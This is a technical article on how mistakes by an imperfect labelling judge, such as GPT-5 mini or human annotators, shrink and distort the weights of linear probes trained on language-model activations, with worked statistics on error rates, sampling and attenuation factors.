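# Shrunken probe weights: training linear probes on the labels of an imperfect judge

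## Probes, judges and the two places where error can enter

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers attach to a neural network in order to predict, from the network's internal activations, some property of the text that the network is processing. The property might be whether a statement is true, whether a user's request belongs to a cyberattack, or whether a language model has just made up a citation. Activations are the numbers that the network computes on its way from input to output. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a large language model produces a vector of several thousand of them, and one such vector, x, is the probe's input. The probe has one weight for each activation, collected in a vector w, and a single constant b, the intercept. Most often it is a logistic regression:

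P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here Y is the true label, 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Raising activation j by one unit adds w_j to the log-odds of Y = 1, which is the logarithm of P/(1 − P).

A researcher fits the probe by finding the w and b that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes the activations at a sentence's last token for grammaticality, adds a multiple of the squared length of w to the training loss and tunes that multiple on held-out data. The penalty shortens w even when every label is right, so a short w is not in itself a sign of bad labels.

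Probes are popular because they take very little compute to run. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Their best probes, which were more elaborate than a linear one, did better than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work contributed to misuse monitors that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

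Training labels are harder to get. Sometimes the researcher knows the truth in advance. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a probe trained on statements already sorted into true and false. Sometimes experts do the labelling, as cybersecurity specialists did for the short attack prompts of Kramár and colleagues, who still suspect that labelling errors explain some of their classifiers' poor scores. But when the property concerns newly generated model text, every output needs a label, and labelling thousands by hand is expensive. So researchers use a judge, which here means whatever model or person supplies the labels. The judge's answer is the judge label, Y*.

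Two papers train hallucination detectors on labels from a language model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet access to web search and had it pick out names, dates and citations in long answers and mark each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated, gave each entity's label to its tokens, and trained a linear probe of the form above. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini to compare short answers with reference answers, because annotating their own generations by hand at that scale "was not feasible". Their detector is a small network ending in a linear layer. For comparison, they trained other methods on the same labels, including a logistic regression on last-token activations.

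Such judges make mistakes, though estimates of how many vary a good deal. GPT-4 matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples in *HALP* (2026), a study of vision-language models, and GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91% of 180 examples in *CrossHallu* (2026). But *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that automated labels agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two humans agreed with each other.

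### Counting a judge's mistakes

A single agreement figure hides the distinctions that matter for a probe. To see them, one needs a gold sample, a set of examples for which both the true label and the judge label are known. Fujikawa and Sato took theirs from TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark that comes with human labels. They ran GPT-5 mini over 2,000 answers and dropped those that it first called hallucinated and then cleared on a second look. The remaining 1,853 came out like this:

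| | Truly hallucinated (Y = 1) | Truly correct (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge label 1 | 869 | 83 | 952 |
| Judge label 0 | 4 | 897 | 901 |
| Total | 873 | 980 | 1,853 |

Each column gives one of the judge's error rates. The false-positive rate α is the share of true 0s that the judge marks 1, here 83/980, or 8.5%. The false-negative rate β is the share of true 1s that it marks 0, here 4/873, or 0.5%. Youden's J combines them as 1 − α − β. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.91 for this one. Prevalence is the share of examples whose true label is 1, here 873/1,853, or 47%.

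The proportions within each row show how often each of the judge's labels is correct, which is what someone with only those labels would want to know. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the judge's 1s that are truly 1 (869/952, or 91%), and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of its 0s that are truly 0 (897/901, or 99.6%). Epidemiologists calculate the same quantities from the same kind of table. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, for example, gives formulas for PPV and NPV alongside sensitivity (1 − β) and specificity (1 − α).

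The row figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even if α and β do. If this judge's error rates stay the same but the prevalence falls to 10%, the PPV drops from 91% to 57%, because there are many more true 0s for the judge to get wrong. Datasets do differ this much. In the training sets of Fujikawa and Sato, GPT-5 mini labelled between 9% and 66% of the answers as hallucinated, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote the answers.

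It also matters which examples the judge gets wrong. Under class-conditional noise, the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label, so every correct answer has the same 8.5% chance of being wrongly flagged. Under input-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the example's content, and therefore on its activations. The 83 false positives look input-dependent, since Fujikawa and Sato report that they were typically factually right answers that were hedged or incompletely phrased.

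### The textbook result, and why it is about something else

Statisticians have worried about mismeasured data since the nineteenth century, and their best-known result concerns errors in the input of a regression. Suppose that a continuous outcome y depends on a single input x, and that the instrument records x + u in place of x, where u is random noise with mean zero, unrelated to x or to y. The least-squares slope is the covariance between the recorded input and y, divided by the variance of the recorded input. The noise adds nothing to the covariance, because it has no relation to y, but it does add its own variance to the denominator. In a large sample the fitted slope therefore comes out as

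true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of x, the slope shrinks to 0.8 of its true value, and collecting more data of the same quality does not correct it. This shrinkage towards zero is called attenuation, and the general subject is called errors in variables. Hausman (2001) reviews the result in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*. At MIT he used to call it the "iron law of econometrics": estimates are usually smaller than expected. The formula applies to linear regression with one noisy input. For logistic regression it is only an approximation, which is reasonable when the effect or the measurement error is small, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. With several noisy inputs, a single factor of this kind is not enough to describe the effect.

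If the noise is in the outcome instead, the instrument records x correctly but gives y + e in place of y. The covariance of x with y + e is the covariance of x with y plus the covariance of x with e, which is zero if the noise is unrelated to x. The denominator, the variance of x, is also unaffected. The slope is therefore unchanged on average, and the only drawback, as Hausman notes, is a less precise estimate.

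A probe's inputs are activations, which the researcher reads directly from the network, so the judge's mistakes affect only the outcome, Y*. The attenuation formula does not apply to these mistakes because it depends on var(u), the variance of the error in the inputs. The result that noise in the outcome is harmless does not apply either.

### Why a wrong binary label is not ordinary noise

The harmless case requires an error that is unrelated to the true label, which is impossible when the label is yes-or-no. The judge's error is e = Y* − Y, its label minus the true label. When the true label is 1, e can only be 0 or −1, and when the true label is 0, e can only be 0 or +1. The average error is therefore −β among the true 1s and +α among the true 0s. Even a judge that flips 10% of labels at random (α = β = 10%) brings the average labels of the two groups closer together. Its errors may cancel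 in the overall count of 1s, but they do not cancel within either group. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models*, a US Census Bureau working paper, describes error in a binary outcome as "necessarily non-classical" and reports that it biases both linear and non-linear models even when nothing else is mismeasured.

For class-conditional noise the consequence takes two lines to derive. The average error given the truth is α − (α + β)Y, so the covariance of any activation with the error is −(α + β) times its covariance with Y. Adding that to the covariance with Y itself leaves

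cov(x, Y*) = (1 − α − β) cov(x, Y) = J · cov(x, Y)

A least-squares fit to the judge's labels therefore has every slope multiplied by J. This looks just like the effect of the iron law, but the cause and the factor are different.

A logistic probe behaves similarly but less neatly. The judge can produce a 1 in two ways, by recognising a true 1, which has probability (1 − β)P(Y = 1 | x), or by raising a false alarm on a true 0, which has probability α(1 − P(Y = 1 | x)). The sum is the expression that Hausman gives for misclassified binary outcomes, in the notation used here:

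P(Y* = 1 | x) = α + (1 − α − β) σ(w·x + b)

This curve stays between α and 1 − β, however clear-cut the example. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling pipeline on Wikipedia passages into which they had planted known errors. It caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If those rates applied evenly to all examples, the chance of a judge label of 1 would stay between 0.16 and 0.81, even for entities whose true status could be read perfectly from the activations. An ordinary logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so its closest fit to the compressed curve has, roughly speaking, a gentler slope, which means smaller weights.

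Suppose, for example, that a single activation is either 0 or 1, and that the property is present in 10% of examples when the activation is 0 and in 90% when it is 1. With true labels, the fitted weight is the difference in log-odds between the two groups, 4.39. A judge with α = β = 10% would label the property as present in 18% and 82% of examples instead, which reduces the weight to 3.03. That is 0.69 of the original weight, less than J, which is 0.8. How much a logistic weight shrinks evidently depends on more than the judge's error rates.

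All of this assumes that J is positive, or equivalently that α + β < 1. Hausman describes this condition as relatively weak, since it fails only when the judge is so bad that its labels are on average no guide to the truth. If J were negative, the labels would be negatively correlated with the truth and the weights would change sign.

### Length, direction and intercept

A judge can disturb three things, one of which is the size of the probe's weights, and people who use probes do not all depend on the same one.

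The length of w determines how quickly the predicted probability changes with the activations, and so how confident the probe is. If the length is halved while the direction stays the same, the probe still ranks every example in the same order. The AUC, the usual measure for such detectors, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on this order and does not change. But the shorter length does affect any use that relies on the probability itself. Obeso and colleagues illustrate their detector with a legal text in which they highlight tokens according to the probe's score and leave out scores below 0.4. A probe with the same ranking but shorter weights would highlight a different set of tokens. Kramár and colleagues avoid this dependence by choosing their thresholds on validation data, so a rescaled probe would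 get rescaled thresholds.

The direction of w, meaning the proportions between its weights, determines which activations count and how the examples rank. Researchers also rely on it when they interpret w as the network's representation of truth or deceit. The least-squares derivation above multiplies every slope by the same J, so the direction doesn't change. Errors that depend on the input can change it. Suppose that some activation tracks hedging and has nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. If the judge tends to mark hedged answers as hallucinated, that activation helps to predict Y*, and the probe gives it weight when its weight should have been zero. Fujikawa and Sato warned of this sort of risk, that a probe could learn "the judge's idiosyncrasies rather than factual error".

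The intercept b moves all the probabilities up or down, and unequal error rates affect it most visibly. In the TruthfulQA sample, GPT-5 mini labelled 51% of the answers hallucinated when 47% were. If only 10% were hallucinated, the same error rates would lead it to label almost 18% that way. Together with the length of w, the intercept also determines where the probe switches from 0 to 1 at a cut-off of one half. In the example with a single activation, the errors are symmetric and w and b shrink in proportion, so the switch stays halfway between the two values and the judge's errors change no decisions. With GPT-5 mini's unequal error rates, a judge-label probability of one half corresponds to a true probability of about 0.46, so even a probe that predicted the judge perfectly would be slightly too quick to call an answer hallucinated.

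The attenuation factor measures how much the weight shrinks. It is the fitted weight divided by the weight that true labels would have given on the same activations with the same penalty, and it equals 0.69 in the example above. Nobody appears to have measured it directly for a judge-labelled probe on a language model. Doing so would require true labels for the whole training set, which the judge's labels were meant to replace.

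## Measuring how often a judge is wrong, and on which examples

Measuring the judge itself takes true labels only for a sample. The procedure is:

1. Draw a gold sample from the pool that supplies the probe's training data.
2. Ask people to label it, using the definition of the property that the probe should learn, and without sight of the judge's labels.
3. Put the two sets of labels into a two-by-two table.
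4. Compute α, β and J, with confidence intervals.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for subgroups, such as long and short answers.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

Epidemiologists do the same thing with the diagnostic codes in medical records, which also stand in for a truth that takes a lot of work to check. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, allow a validation sample from outside the study, provided that its patients are exchangeable with the study's own. The table for GPT-5 mini comes from an outside sample. Fujikawa and Sato checked the judge on TruthfulQA but trained their detectors on other benchmarks, and they warn that the agreement rate is specific to TruthfulQA. They also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabel 3,600 answers from four of those other benchmarks, and the two judges agreed on 94.1% of them. But on BioASQ,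 a set of biomedical questions, Sonnet marked 24–42% of answers as hallucinated, while GPT-5 mini marked 34–49%. The difference came mostly from list answers that were partly correct. At least one of the two judges therefore probably has different error rates on BioASQ than on the other benchmarks.

Filtering is another reason not to borrow error rates. Fujikawa and Sato's published α of 8.5% is for a two-pass procedure, in which they dropped 147 TruthfulQA answers after the second pass. If all 147 were correct, a single call to the judge would have had an α of (83 + 147)/(980 + 147), or 20%.

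The people who label the sample should not see the judge's answers, because they may defer to the judge. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether coding models had invented packages or claimed to do the impossible. They labelled 138 responses blind, then re-examined and settled every disagreement with the judge. That probably improves the labels, but it can only raise the measured agreement, because a response that the human and the judge both got wrong is never re-examined. Re-examining a random share of the agreements as well would reduce this bias.

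Annotators also need a precise definition of the label. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, an answer counts as hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference answer or contains a specific false detail. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination, but "I am not sure" is not. Even with this definition, two annotators disagreed on 29 of 300 answers.

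Annotation is even harder when the source documents are long. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers that language models wrote from documents of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The team therefore collected between two and six votes per sentence in the first round of labelling. Without such precautions, the annotators' mistakes are counted as the judge's in the table. For example, a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 10% of the time if it were compared with an annotator who is wrong 10% of the time.

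### From the table to the error rates

Each error rate is a proportion p of some number n of gold examples, and its approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For α, n is the number of true 0s, and for β it is the number of true 1s, not the size of the whole sample. GPT-5 mini's α of 8.5%, measured on 980 true 0s, has a margin of ±1.7 points. The formula is unreliable when there are very few errors, as with β, where the judge made 4 errors on 873 true 1s. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, puts β between 0.2% and 1.2%. The two columns of the table contain different answers, so the sampling variances of α and β add, and J is 0.91 ± 0.02.

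In the same table, GPT-5 mini's accuracy is 1,766/1,853, or 95.3%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. 83 of GPT-5 mini's 87 errors are false positives, but a judge with α = β = 4.7% would have the same accuracy. Accuracy also depends on prevalence. With the same α and β, GPT-5 mini would be 92% accurate on data where 10% of answers are hallucinated and 99% accurate where 90% are. At a prevalence of 5%, a judge that always answers 0 is 95% accurate, even though its J is 0.

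We can therefore know a judge's accuracy and still know very little about its error rates. *HALP* reports only the 97% agreement on 200 examples, or about six disagreements. Across the whole dataset, the vision-language models hallucinated on roughly 11% of questions. If the 200 examples had the same proportion, about 22 of them were hallucinations, and the judge could have missed anywhere from none of those to more than a quarter.

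Small samples have the same problem even when the full table is available. With 100 true 0s and an α of 8.5%, the interval is ±5.5 points, or 3% to 14%. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 750 true 0s. For a rare property, β is harder to estimate than α because a random sample contains few true 1s. At a prevalence of 5%, a sample of 400 contains only about 20, and if the judge misses 2 of them, the Wilson interval for β runs from 3% to 30%.

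### Sampling by judge label

Sampling separately from the examples that the judge marked 1 and those it marked 0 can yield more true 1s for the same labeling effort. Suppose a judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 answers, and annotators label 200 flagged answers and 200 unflagged ones. They find 80 true 1s among the flagged answers and 2 among the unflagged, for a total of 82. A random sample of 400 answers would have contained about 23.

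The PPV (80/200) and the NPV (198/200) can be read straight from this sample, but α and β cannot, because flagged answers are heavily over-represented. Each sampled flagged answer stands for 6 in the pool (1,200/200) and each unflagged one for 44 (8,800/200), so the counts need multiplying by those weights first:

| | True 1s: sampled, then weighted | True 0s: sampled, then weighted |
|---|---|---|
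| Judge label 1 | 80 → 480 | 120 → 720 |
| Judge label 0 | 2 → 88 | 198 → 8,712 |

The raw counts would give an α of 120/318, or 38%, and a β of 2/82, or 2%. After weighting, α is 720/9,432, or 8%, and β is 88/568, or 15%. Someone who skipped the weighting would conclude that the judge raises too many false alarms and misses almost nothing.

The estimate of β is still fragile because it depends on two answers with a weight of 44 each. A third such answer would have raised the estimate to 22%. If β is what matters, it makes sense to label more unflagged answers than flagged ones. A second judge can also help by picking out unflagged answers to check more closely, as long as every answer keeps a known chance of selection, which determines its weight.

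The interval formula above doesn't hold for weighted counts, but bootstrapping works, and Goldstein and colleagues recommend it as a default. One draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers, with replacement, from those already labelled, recomputes α and β, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval for each is the middle 95% of its values, though it is still rough with only two missed positives.

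### How much real judges differ

Chen and colleagues ran one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt, on four benchmarks in which models answer questions from a given text. They report its accuracy, precision (the PPV) and recall (1 − β), from which α can be calculated. On TRIVIA+ the judge was 74.9% accurate, close to the 77% of a single trained annotator, with an α of 29% and a β of 18%. On Dolly it missed 35% of the hallucinations. Since the judge was the same, the differences must come from the data or from how each benchmark's annotators defined a hallucination.

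The definition in a judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *The Labeling Problem* used GPT-5 mini with different prompts to judge 900 answers that three small models gave to 300 questions. Under one prompt, the judge had to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support. Reference answers are often only a word or two long, so this penalised answers that added something true, and the judge made 266 false positives and 13 false negatives. Under another prompt, it had to flag only contradictions and specific false details, as the human annotators had. False positives fell to 56 and false negatives rose to 60. The second prompt was also longer and more structured, but in a control experiment that kept the definition at factual correctness, changing the structure altered only 4% of the labels, compared with about a third when the definition changed.

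The same change of definition affected other judges differently. GPT-5.4 went from 381 false positives and 4 false negatives to 76 and 47. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already close to the human definition, went from 84 and 43 to 54 and 58. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 216 and 108 to 26 and 260. A user who tightens a judge's prompt therefore needs a new table, preferably from fresh gold examples, because the old ones will overstate the accuracy of a prompt tuned on them.

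| Source | Judge and data | Accuracy | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujikawa and Sato | GPT-5 mini, two passes, TruthfulQA | 95.3% | 8.5% | 0.5% | 0.91 |
| Dasu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, code responses | 94.2% | 5% | 7% | 0.88 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HaluEval | 81.5% | 24% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RAGTruth | 80.6% | 21% | 14% | 0.65 |
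| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TRIVIA+ | 74.9% | 29% | 18% | 0.53 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Dolly | 69.7% | 27% | 35% | 0.38 |
| *The Labeling Problem* | GPT-5 mini, unsupported claims count | 69.0% | 53% | 3% | 0.43 |
| *The Labeling Problem* | GPT-5 mini, only false claims count | 87.1% | 11% | 15% | 0.74 |

J determines how much the slopes of a least-squares probe shrink, and it does not always rise with accuracy. The judge was slightly more accurate on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, but its J was slightly lower on HaluEval. A judge can also flag about the right number of answers and mislabel many of them. In the last row, GPT-5 mini flagged answers as hallucinated at a rate within half a percentage point of the human rate, because 56 false positives nearly cancelled 60 false negatives, but 116 of its 900 labels were wrong.

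### Testing whether the errors depend on the input

These rates are averages over examples, so they don't show whether the judge's errors depend on the input. That is worth testing, because input-dependent errors can change the probe's direction as well as shrink its weights.

The test has to be run separately on the true 0s and the true 1s. GPT-5 mini's errors on TruthfulQA fall almost entirely on correct answers, so in the pooled sample any feature that helps predict correctness also helps predict errors, even if the errors are random among the correct answers. The true 0s all have the same true label, so a feature can't predict errors among them just by predicting correctness. If a feature still predicts which of them the judge marks 1, the noise is not class-conditional.

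For a yes-or-no feature Z, such as whether an answer is long, Goldstein and colleagues do this with one logistic regression on the gold sample. In the notation used here it is

P(Y* = 1 | Y, Z) = σ(a₀ + a₁Y + a₂Z + a₃YZ)

The false-positive rate is σ(a₀) for short answers and σ(a₀ + a₂) for long ones. The judge correctly labels a fraction σ(a₀ + a₁) of the short true 1s and σ(a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃) of the long ones. Class-conditional noise requires a₂ and a₃ to be zero, which any statistics package can test. You can add other features the same way, such as a count of hedging words or the identity of the model that wrote the answer.

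*The Labeling Problem* contains enough detail to try this on a real judge. With the better of the two definitions, GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 31 of the 147 correct answers by Mistral-7B, or 21%, but only 25 of the 352 correct answers by the other two models, or 7%. The difference is more than four standard errors, so this judge's noise is not class-conditional. Length is a likely part of the reason. The three judges that agreed best with the human annotator disagreed with that annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. (These figures pool true 0s and true 1s, and the two human annotators also agreed less on the longest answers, so some of the rise is probably human error.)

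An experiment shows more directly than a regression can that the judge was responding to the elaboration itself. The researchers removed the extra material from a set of answers and had GPT-5 mini judge them again, using the prompt for counting unsupported claims. The judge's false-positive rate fell from 53% to 23%.

Surface features only cover the causes of error that someone has thought of. For a probe, it matters more whether the activations predict the judge's errors, because the activations are what the probe will use. To test this, one can fit a second probe to the true 0s in the gold sample, with the judge's error as the label, and another to the true 1s. There are thousands of activations and few errors. With 83 false positives, a logistic regression on all the activations can separate errors from non-errors perfectly even if the errors are random. The score therefore has to come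 from held-out examples, and it helps to reduce the activations to a few dimensions before fitting. A held-out AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the errors depend on the input. To check whether an AUC is clearly above 0.5, one can shuffle the error marks among the true 0s many times, refit each time, and count how often the shuffled marks give an AUC at least as high.

Failing to find a pattern in the judge's errors is weak evidence that none exists. Four false negatives are too few to reveal any pattern, and 83 false positives are enough to reveal only a strong one. Goldstein and colleagues argue that, given the uncertainty of a typical validation study, the most defensible default is to assume that error rates differ between groups. That seems right for language-model judges, where the known cases of such differences involve hedging, length and elaboration.

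### What several judges can reveal without gold labels

If gold labels are too expensive, we can still learn something about judges' error rates from how often they agree. The usual method goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. In their model, each example has an unknown true label, and each judge k has its own error rates α_k and β_k. The crucial assumption is that the judges' errors are independent given the true label.

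Three judges are enough, as a count of unknowns suggests. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must sum to one, so there are seven independent observed numbers for seven unknowns (three α's, three β's and the prevalence). Two judges give only three numbers for five unknowns. The fitting usually starts from the majority vote and alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current error rates and prevalence to calculate the probability that each example is a true 1. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the prevalence and each judge's error rates as weighted proportions. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Swapping all the inferred 0s and 1s would fit the votes equally well, so one also has to assume that the judges are better than guessing on the whole.

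A short calculation shows where the information comes from. If π is the prevalence and judges 1 and 2 err independently given the truth, the covariance of their labels is

c₁₂ = J₁J₂ π(1 − π)

With a third judge one can combine the three covariances so that J₂ and J₃ cancel:

J₁² π(1 − π) = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

So a judge gets a high J if it agrees with the others more than they agree with each other. Shared mistakes can therefore distort the estimates. Suppose three judges have α = β = 20%, so that J = 0.6, and the prevalence is 50%. If their errors are independent, every covariance is 0.09 and the formula correctly returns 0.6. If judges 1 and 2 are copies of each other, c₁₂ rises to 0.25, and the formula gives the two copies a J of 1 and the third judge a J of 0.36, although all three are equally good. The formula would also underestimate the third judge's J if that judge were more accurate than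 the copies.

Judges built on the same language model give nearly the same labels. Chen and colleagues made a second version of their judge by adding three worked examples to the prompt. On TRIVIA+ it was 74% accurate, about the same as the original, and the two agreed on 93% of answers, compared with about 63% if their errors had been independent. Judges from different companies are a better choice, but their errors can still be correlated. Under the prompt that counted unsupported claims, all seven judges in *The Labeling Problem* made more false positives than false negatives, and true elaborations are a plausible common cause. Dawid and Skene's method would tend to treat that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

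The method is safer for comparing human annotators who work separately. Chen and colleagues used it to drop several weak annotators before their second round of labelling. With language-model judges, you still need a small gold sample to check the independence assumption. If it holds, two judges should both be wrong on about α₁α₂ of the true 0s. If the figure is much higher, their agreement can't be trusted.

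## How far errors unrelated to the input shrink the weights

A judge's error rates, the prevalence, and the strength of the signal in the activations determine how much the judge's mistakes shrink a probe's weights. The calculation assumes that the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Real judges such as GPT-5 mini break this assumption, so for them the results are a baseline rather than an exact forecast. The calculation also assumes that there are many more training examples than activations, so that chance has little effect on the fitted weights.

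### The probability of a judge label

Let p be the probability that an example's true label is 1. As before, the judge can mark it 1 by recognising a true 1 or by raising a false alarm, so the probability p* of a judge label of 1 is

p* = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + Jp

If the true labels follow a logistic curve, then p = σ(w·x + b), and

P(Y* = 1 | x) = α + J·σ(w·x + b)

This is the compressed curve from before, which runs only from α to 1 − β. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates on TRIVIA+ (α = 29%, β = 18%), no answer could have a judge-label probability below 0.29 or above 0.82. On the log-odds scale, which a logistic probe's weights use, the judge labels would stay between −0.90 and 1.52, while the true log-odds have no limit in either direction.

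The formula also implies that a small change in a single activation changes p* by J times as much as it changes p, for every x. Economists call such effects on the probability marginal effects, and Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) established this result for them in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* summarizes the result by stating that the observed effects differ from the true ones in proportion to the sum of the error rates.

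The effect on the weights also depends on the type of probe, because none of the usual linear probes fits this curve and each has its own attenuation factor. A least-squares probe fits a straight line to the labels, a difference-in-means probe compares two averages, and a logistic probe fits a curve that runs all the way from 0 to 1.

### Two probes with exact answers

A least-squares probe predicts the label with a linear function c + v·x. As the covariance calculation showed, the judge's errors multiply every slope by exactly J and change the constant from c to α + Jc. This holds for any distribution of activations, any prevalence and any strength of signal. It also holds with a penalty on the squared length of v. The slopes then solve (S + λI)v = cov(x, Y*), where S is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is the size of the penalty. Neither S nor λ depends on the labels, so multiplying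 the right-hand side by J multiplies v by J.

A difference-in-means probe takes its weights from the average activations of the two classes:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation vector of the examples labelled 1, and μ₀ is the average for the examples labelled 0. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses this probe alongside a logistic regression and a support vector machine to separate rhetorical questions from informational ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it to check a logistic truth probe in medical question answering, because it involves no fitting and no penalty.

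With a judge's labels, each average mixes the two classes. Among the examples that the judge marks 1, a share PPV are true 1s, whose average is μ₁. The rest are false alarms. Under class-conditional noise these are a random sample of the true 0s, so their average is μ₀. The same reasoning applies to the judge's 0s, and the two averages come out as

judge's 1s: PPV·μ₁ + (1 − PPV)·μ₀

judge's 0s: NPV·μ₀ + (1 − NPV)·μ₁

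Subtracting the second from the first leaves (PPV + NPV − 1)(μ₁ − μ₀), so the attenuation factor is exactly PPV + NPV − 1. For GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA, that is 0.913 + 0.996 − 1 = 0.91, almost the same as its J.

The two factors are not always so close. To see how they are related, let p now be the prevalence, so that p* = α + Jp is the share of examples that the judge marks 1. For any yes-or-no label, the covariance with x equals the variance of the label times the difference in means. The variance is p(1 − p) for the true labels and p*(1 − p*) for the judge's. Since the judge's errors multiply the covariance by J, they must multiply the difference in means by

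PPV + NPV − 1 = J · p(1 − p) / [p*(1 − p*)]

The factor is below J when the judge's labels vary more than the true labels. This happens mainly when a property is rare and the judge marks it as present too often.

### Rare properties

The table below gives the difference-in-means factor for GPT-5 mini's error rates on TruthfulQA at several prevalences. The last column is for an imaginary judge with the two error rates swapped and the same J of 0.91. Either judge would shrink a least-squares probe's slopes to 91% of their size at every prevalence.

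| Prevalence | α = 8.5%, β = 0.5% | α = 0.5%, β = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.67 |

At a prevalence of 5%, a false-positive rate of 8.5% produces more false positives than there are true 1s. The average of the judge's 1s is then mostly an average of true 0s, and the difference in means shrinks to 38% of its length. False negatives do much less harm, because the few true 1s that the judge misses are averaged with a large number of true 0s. For a rare property, the factor is close to the PPV, so of two judges with the same J, the one with fewer false positives is the better choice.

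Balancing the training set by judge label does not reduce the shrinkage. Suppose a pool of 10,000 answers contains 500 hallucinations. With GPT-5 mini's error rates, the judge marks about 1,300 answers as hallucinated, and about 500 of those labels are right. If the researcher keeps all 1,300 and draws another 1,300 at random from the answers that the judge marked 0, 62% of the 1s in the training set are still false. PPV and NPV are proportions within the judge's two groups, and drawing at random from a group does not change them, so the factor is still 0.38.

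Choosing a pool with more true 1s before the judge labels it does help, for instance by using answers to questions that the model tends to get wrong. Raising the prevalence from 5% to 20% would almost double the factor, from 0.38 to 0.74, if the judge's error rates stayed the same on the harder questions.

### The logistic probe

A logistic probe's weights describe changes in log-odds, so we need to know how the log-odds of a judge label respond to the log-odds of a true label. Raise the true log-odds by a small amount t:

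1. The true probability p rises by p(1 − p)t.
2. The judge-label probability p* rises by J times that, or J·p(1 − p)t.
3. The log-odds of p* rise by this amount divided by p*(1 − p*).

So at any given p, the judge's errors multiply changes in log-odds by

J · p(1 − p) / [p*(1 − p*)]

If the signal is weak, p is close to the prevalence for every example, so the multiplier is nearly constant. A logistic curve with all its weights shrunk by that multiplier then fits the judge's labels well, an approximation Neuhaus derived in 1999. When p equals the prevalence, the expression is the same as the difference-in-means factor. The table above therefore also applies to logistic probes with a weak signal, and balancing by judge label doesn't help them either.

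With a strong signal, p varies from example to example, and so does the multiplier. For a judge with α = β = 10%, the multiplier is 0.80 where p is 0.5, 0.49 where p is 0.1, and 0.15 where p is 0.02. A strong signal puts p near 0 or 1 for many examples, where the multiplier is small, so the weights shrink more than they do with a weak signal.

The single yes-or-no activation is again the easiest case to calculate, because the probe can match the judge-label probability in both groups exactly. The fitted weight is then the difference in log-odds between the groups. With the same judge, it comes out as follows:

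| True probabilities in the two groups | Weight with true labels | Weight with judge labels | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 4.39 | 3.03 | 69% |
| 0.02 and 0.98 | 7.78 | 4.06 | 52% |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 13.81 | 4.38 | 32% |

The activation's weight cannot exceed 4.39, the difference in log-odds between 0.1 and 0.9, however well the activation separates the classes. For a judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates on TRIVIA+, the maximum would be 2.4. A very good probe and a decent one can therefore end up with similar weights if the same judge labels their training data.

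Even an accurate judge shrinks the weight noticeably when the signal is strong. With α = β = 2%, groups with true probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 get judge-label probabilities of 0.039 and 0.961, and the weight falls by 18%, from 7.78 to 6.40, although J is 0.96. Hausman later summarised simulations he ran with two co-authors, in which misclassifying as little as 2% of outcomes could bias the estimates significantly even in large samples.

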